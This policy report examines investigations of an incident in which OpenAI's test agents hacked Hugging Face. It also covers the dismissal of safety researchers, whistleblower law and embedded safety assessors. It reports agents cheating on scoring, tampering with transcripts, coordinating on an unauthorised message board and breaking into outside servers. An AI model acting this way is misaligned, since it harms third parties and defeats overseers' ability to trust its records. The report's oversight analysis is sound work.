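The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI had the right to redact any other nonpublic information, which it used to protect what it considered intellectual property. It removed details of how it had trained the research model, how often the agents' workspaces had reset and the size of the agents' budgets.

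OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased many of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from the verbatim excerpts.

Paraphrases may be enough for a general account, but they are poor evidence of intent. The agents' notes were clipped and ambiguous, and the investigators admit they were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. A reader who sees only the paraphrase has to accept their interpretation. Anyone who wanted to use these passages in a lawsuit would need the original text from OpenAI.

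The one safeguard against misleading redactions was that the investigators could state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge. They wrote that it had not. This is much better than silent redaction because the opposite statement would have embarrassed OpenAI. It still depends on the investigators' judgement, since nobody outside can compare the redacted report with the original.

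OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say they stand by their conclusions. But they also disclose that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

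### Using AI to read the transcripts

Three people could not have read this evidence in six days. If we again assume one million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read it all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

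GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have caught one. Running the same searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its agents' reasoning.

Because the investigators relied on AI, some of the report's findings are more reliable than others. Counting the messages was fairly mechanical, and the investigators used two methods to check whether the transcripts were complete. The figures on motives are less reliable because an AI model sorted the agents' reasoning into categories and nobody had time to inspect the results carefully.

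### Altered transcripts as evidence

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes they noticed were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents apparently aimed to fool the test's automatic scoring, and the investigators found little sign of any intent to deceive people. Because a skilful alteration would be harder to detect, 7% is better read as a minimum.

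The agents tampered with the record of their commands and results, which is normally more reliable than a chain of thought. They don't seem to have tried to alter their chains of thought, in which they often discussed the tampering openly. An investigator given only the tool logs would have found it much harder to tell which entries were false.

Transcripts still have some value as evidence, because the investigators found no sign of alteration in most of them and hundreds of agents described the same events. But a single transcript is weak proof of a disputed action if the agent could affect how the system recorded it. The best corroboration is a record the agent could not access, such as the victim's server logs.

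In a US federal court, whoever offers a record as evidence must show enough for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. For a computer log, that often means describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. After this incident, a developer that is sued over an agent's conduct could argue that the agent falsified the log. The plaintiff would probably need the developer's other logs to respond, and the developer would have custody of those too.

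Ordinary gaps affected far more transcripts than tampering did. Most were missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its workspace had reset, and some ended too early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues in the text and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates are good enough for a general chronology, but they might not show which of two agents found a stolen password first.

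By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running it and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done so extensively.

### OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it.

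The two reports seem to conflict on the altered transcripts. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents changed the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers, who understood them to be the real ones. OpenAI may have been referring to a different log, or to attempts during training. It had already received a draft containing the researchers' finding, so it could have explained the difference. Someone with access to both sets of logs could probably settle the question quickly.

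The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. The investigators think most mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on tasks they believed were impossible. According to the unchecked AI classification, in a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, about 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scoring system, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. But the reports agree that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

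OpenAI's report contains much more about what its staff knew, and some of it is damaging. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert and found that agents in the same hacking test were using Artifactory to communicate. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not appreciate the significance of the message board at that time.

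If that is right, the warning reached some staff but not the people who could have acted on it. Internal messages from late June would show whether anyone tried to pass it on. The independent investigators could not assess this because OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so the only public account of that response comes from OpenAI. Alabama is trying to fill this gap by requesting complaints about model testing.

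Lawyers may also dispute access to the analysis by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that OpenAI says was among the outside experts it retained to assist its lawyers. OpenAI could claim that this analysis is privileged as confidential legal work. The logs CrowdStrike studied would not become privileged for that reason, but a state might have to repeat the analysis itself.

Hugging Face's records were the main check that did not come from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its logs. This was strong evidence that the two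 companies were investigating the same attack.

Both sets of records also date the end of the attack to 13 July, when Hugging Face reported shutting the agents out and the transcripts show them losing access. Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face could have established that someone broke in, but it could not have learned from its own logs that hundreds of agents had organised the attack among themselves, or that one had refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious.

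### Objections to the terms

Critics were mostly unhappy with OpenAI rather than the investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring developers, after serious incidents, to give a neutral body the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has.

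In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which he thought showed "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about its decisions and safety culture. He found the investigators' report far more revealing. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish a good deal that was embarrassing, which is some evidence that its right to redact their report did not make it harmless to the company. This doesn't show what the report would have contained without those restrictions.

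The investigators defend the arrangement on practical grounds and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They arrived while OpenAI's own inquiry was still going on, so they could question the people collecting the data and ask for more. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and eventually let them process data ten times as fast as on the first visit. A court case might have given them fuller access, but probably not within six weeks of the attack.

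Three well-informed people, working quickly, learned much more than the public would otherwise have known, and their report improved with each visit. But OpenAI decided which questions they could ask, and it excluded those most likely to reflect badly on its management. The arrangement also relied on goodwill inside the company. Duball notes that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had been its contact with METR and Redwood.

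### What a root-cause investigation needs

In late July, just before the first visit, METR had proposed that AI companies track serious misbehaviour by agents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. The investigations would try to establish whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy would work. The Decoder summarises the access METR thought investigators would need, which was considerably more than its own staff received.

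| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
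| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| For a deeper study, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the scope |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good preliminary investigation. The first requirement may be the hardest to meet because OpenAI had locked the research model away for safety. OpenAI could let investigators run the model on an isolated machine, but they would have to be confident that it was better isolated than last time.

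OpenAI searched its own training records for the cause, and reports that cheating increased during the runs that produced the research model. In one case an agent broke into where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which would have encouraged similar behaviour later. OpenAI also found that agents shared more information through unauthorised channels as training went on.

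This is a plausible explanation of the attack, and OpenAI has little obvious reason to invent it, since it puts much of the blame on the company's own training. But OpenAI chose which runs to search, defined misconduct, and published charts covering only some of the training. It could have missed a cause outside those definitions. An outsider would need the logs of those runs and the resulting model to check the explanation, and OpenAI offered neither on any of the three visits.

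## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI employees for each new set of records. On 1 October 2026, five weeks after the investigators published their report, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons, and too little is public to say who is right.

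Tomek Korbak worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### OpenAI's first statement

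OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

The company did not name the organisation or describe the information. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such information could be anything from a trade secret to a fact an evaluator would need to interpret a log.

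### The researchers' accounts

The researchers replied on 8 October with a joint letter to three OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. Each also posted a separate account.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

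Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They write that her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

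Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

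In the letter, the three deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and they point out that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while that investigation was under way.

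They end by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company and avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor. They also want it to protect open discussion with outside researchers and state clearly how its staff may work with them.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, saying it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it did not dismiss people for doing so.

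A spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group but did not answer when asked which policies the three researchers had broken, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and agreed with their recommendations.

All three had called publicly in September for AI companies to slow down or had drawn attention to safety risks. The timing is weak evidence by itself that they were dismissed for speaking out, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development.

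### What remains undisclosed

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any. It has not publicly identified:

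- the documents, messages or facts that it says each researcher mishandled;
- the written rules they allegedly broke, and whether those rules applied at the time;
- who received the information, and whether anyone misused it.

The lawmakers' letter also refers to reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and its disappearing messages setting deletes a message from every participant's phone after a chosen time.

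Fifteen states had asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve everything relevant to the incident. If any of these chats concerned the incident and took place after OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence began, the deleted messages could have been evidence. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), a federal judge in Arizona held this kind of deletion against defendants who had switched to Signal after learning that the government was investigating them. But people also use disappearing messages to protect sensitive conversations from hackers, and nobody has published what these chats contained or when they took place.

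### Three routes for the same transcript

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI has a transcript in which an agent finds another company's password and uses it to break into that company's server. Nobody is hurt. The engineer thinks outsiders should see the transcript.

An engineer is authorised to share a record with METR if OpenAI has agreed that METR may have it and the engineer follows the agreed procedure. OpenAI can limit what METR does with the record. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in September that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" after the Hugging Face incident. Permission to share some records does not necessarily cover others. The agreed period for that investigation began on 26 June, so a transcript from May could have been outside it, even though METR's researchers were already reading hundreds of similar ones.

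If the engineer instead sends the transcript to California's attorney general, the report may be protected whether or not OpenAI permitted it. The engineer must reasonably believe that the transcript shows something the law covers. California's general whistleblower law covers suspected violations of any state or federal law. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime, so an agent breaking into a server would probably qualify.

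Sending the transcript to a journalist without permission would be a leak. OpenAI, at least, would consider sending it to METR without permission a leak too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a problem inside their company, but not those who go to the press or private organisations. Nolan quotes Bullock's view that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Bullock had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared.

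The law therefore protects disclosure of the transcript to officials who may not be able to interpret it, but not to evaluators who can. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI asked for every page as a separate image, which suggests that this lack of expertise is a real problem. An attorney general could address it by hiring evaluators to read what whistleblowers send.

### What the law protects

SB 53, the California law that requires AI developers to keep their safety documents, also protects employees who work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong,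 as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief.

The engineer's transcript might not qualify under SB 53, because a single break-in could fall far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The general whistleblower law covers some disclosures that SB 53 doesn't, but only those about a suspected breach of a law or regulation. An engineer who discovers a dangerous but legal training method might have no protection under either law.

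SB 53 also requires the larger developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to whoever made the report and tell its directors about reports at least every quarter. *OpenAI insiders' call* (Axios, 2024) notes that OpenAI had an anonymous hotline before this law existed. But warnings that reach the right people can still have no effect. The House Democrats' letter describes two employees who told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time.

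A dismissed employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports. Balesni's discussions with board members might, depending on what he told them. If either researcher met the first requirement, OpenAI would have to give its reasons for the dismissal in court, which it has declined to do publicly.

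There still seems to be no general federal law for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger falls below SB 53's threshold. They could report to federal agencies, Congress or their own managers. A worker who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

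Even this bill would not protect an employee who went directly to METR or the press. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, can protect someone who goes public about breaches of certain EU laws if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

### What confidentiality agreements can forbid

A developer can require staff to keep its trade secrets, security details and users' data confidential. It can normally dismiss someone who gives this information to a competitor, a journalist or an unapproved evaluator, even if that person had good motives.

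But an agreement can't override the right to make a protected report. SB 53 forbids developers to adopt contracts or policies that would prevent one. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. None of this gives employees a general right to copy the company's files, and an employee would be unwise to take more than a report needs.

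Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from speaking even where they are unenforceable, because few employees will risk their savings to test them. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped this practice after journalists exposed it.

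The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to tolerate the public release of confidential information about risks if other channels had failed. SB 53 partly addresses their complaint, since an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law, but it does not provide for the public disclosure they wanted.

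### Security and the fear of reporting

Developers have good reasons for strict rules. Transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained working methods for breaking into computers, and agents had collected real passwords. Details of how OpenAI trains its models could help a competitor or a foreign government. A security team also may not be able to tell from the logs whether an employee who messages an outsider privately or opens an executive's email is a careful safety researcher, a careless one or a spy.

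Balesni's practice of removing sensitive details himself shows that he accepted the need for some secrecy. A company might also want a second person to check, because a researcher may not know which harmless-looking detail would help someone attack the company's network.

On the other hand, outside investigators need employees to volunteer information, as OpenAI staff did when they helped METR's team find the missing transcripts. An employee who is afraid of saying too much might answer only the exact question. The investigators would then have less evidence without knowing it.

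Nobody has measured whether the dismissals have had this effect. The main evidence is the letter, whose signatories have an obvious stake but also know their former colleagues. OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns is only partly relevant, because an employee can raise a concern without showing anyone a transcript. Staff who work with evaluators also need to know what they may send.

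OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. He says the company accused him of leaking after he sent a document on safety planning to three outside researchers for comments. He says he had removed the sensitive part first and that such sharing was normal at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, also relays Aschenbrenner's claim that he received a warning for giving the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later cited the memo as the reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

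Strict rules would probably deter legitimate sharing much less if they were specific. OpenAI could list the records its contacts may send to an evaluator, the approved channels, and a person who must answer questions within a day. It could publish these rules without revealing the information they protect. Such rules would not settle what happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, but the next person assigned to talk to METR would know what the job allowed.

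## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and reviewing Anthropic

On 16 November 2026, about six weeks after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, the company announced agreements with four organisations to assess its models from the inside. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer's premises and systems under agreed terms. They can see far more than the public, but the developer keeps custody of the records and has a say in what they publish. METR has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which gave it a great deal of access and then redacted most of METR's best evidence.

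### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said Anthropic was unilaterally committing to provide this access.

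Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by sending prompts.

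Assessors also worked under much stricter contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from some of them. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish and had to treat everything an unreleased model wrote as confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so an assessor who thought the terms had weakened its work might have needed permission to explain why.

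### OpenAI's four agreements

Besides METR, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Goodfire, which builds tools for studying what happens inside a model; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NPR's report, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's description of each assessment.

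| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | Unclear | Unclear; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December |
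| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Models' internal workings | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Transcripts and chain of thought | Training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Unclear | Transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | Many past transcripts; raw chains of thought |
| Approval of staff and further access | OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to | Unclear | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
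| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two public reports | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Public findings | One public report, on released models only |
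| Appeal | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

METR's agreement seems the best suited to finding something OpenAI has missed. It covers only one training run, but METR can decide what to search for and run its own experiments on the checkpoints. These terms are considerably better than those of the six-day investigation.

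Unlike the other assessors, Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Companies don't usually try to buy their auditors, but he also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) capture what the models do. It will have raw chains of thought, documents from OpenAI's safety cases and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and it can use some of its own tools.

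The old transcripts may be the most useful of these, since most of them presumably date from before anyone at OpenAI knew that Transluce would read them. But Transluce will see only a selection of the tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so an unreasonable refusal would embarrass OpenAI.

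This does not help with records that Transluce doesn't know about. To check that its set of records is complete, Transluce will need a second record, such as a list of every run of a particular test. The August investigators needed the agents' message board for the same reason.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could stretch "confidentiality" to exclude a researcher with a history of talking to journalists. Transluce will report rejected requests for access, but the terms don't commit it to reporting rejected staff.

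Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and may request redactions. Almost everything Transluce learns inside OpenAI will be non-public, so OpenAI could ask to remove most of the evidence. The principles OpenAI published in September also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a flawed safety test if the public is already using the model that passed it.

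If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of the executives but still part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce has no outside arbitrator to appeal to.

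The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Suppose it finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from an internal one. The public would learn only the 90% figure and might reasonably conclude that the test works well.

OpenAI presumably doesn't want to tell competitors what its next models can do. But outsiders have no other way to learn about internal models, because no customer uses them or keeps logs of what they did. Under Transluce's terms, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not have published any results on the research model behind most of it.

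Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models. This is better than leaving the findings with the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. It also creates a record of what the directors received, the kind of record that was lost when Meta's lawyers edited the slides for Instagram's head. A court could probably order OpenAI to produce the report in a later lawsuit. But the terms Transluce lists do not require the committee to act on the findings or share them with anyone else.

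Those terms also don't require OpenAI to keep the transcripts after the six weeks. If someone disputes Transluce's conclusions in 2028, the evidence may no longer exist. OpenAI could easily fix this by promising to preserve whatever the assessors relied on. The two organisations plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so they could still add such a promise.

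### Explaining what is missing

Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo's terms are especially restrictive about conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, but Apollo finds no log that proves this and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can't repeat what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

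A reader of that report would know that something was missing but not whether it was trivial. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an engineer can be wrong and an assessor might repeat a rumour as fact. But if no other record supports an accurate remark, the rule also lets OpenAI keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

The right to explain is still an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts. If an assessor says that its main finding depends on evidence OpenAI removed, readers know to be more cautious about that finding than about the others.

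### Less than employee access

Critics mostly object that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them.

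Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that the assessments were happening at all and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he agreed that the assessments did not amount to employee-level access. Transluce says that its own agreement does not amount to employee-level access either.

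OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

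The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold access to Slack, because Anthropic had announced much broader access a month earlier without waiting for a standard. A six-week pilot is long enough to discover practical problems, such as an assessor's software not working on OpenAI's machines.

An assessor could use Slack to find out what happened to a warning like the one in June about the agents' message board. Slack also contains gossip and personal matters that outsiders should not read, so OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels where staff discuss incidents.

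Even generous access would not be enough if it were infrequent, because a developer that knows the assessors will leave in mid-January can postpone an awkward experiment until February. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

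The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

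The auditors will be in place a month before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they may have to audit. The usefulness of the audits will also depend partly on whether an auditor may read transcripts, choose which ones to read and publish what it finds. A company could hire a respected auditor, show it only policy documents and still meet the December deadline.

OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord instead of that pledge, it is holding itself to a much easier commitment.

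In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers shows the danger of the government's approach. He helps AI whistleblowers and so has a professional interest in the subject, but his basic complaint is sound, because a company that can choose its auditor and end the contract has considerable influence over the audit.

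### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outside assessors access closer to an employee's than OpenAI has. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

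Working with outsiders helped Anthropic find a missed incident before the outsiders had read anything. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August only while assembling records for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

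Anthropic then ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had kept the records and someone else was about to read them.

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

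METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a better reason than most, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing.

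Readers can still follow part of the argument because METR published an estimate based on benchmark scores, which puts the speed-up at 1.9 times. But that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. The public evidence is therefore compatible with almost no speed-up or a very large one. The hidden evidence presumably helped METR settle on a figure of about two, but outsiders can't judge whether it supports that figure.

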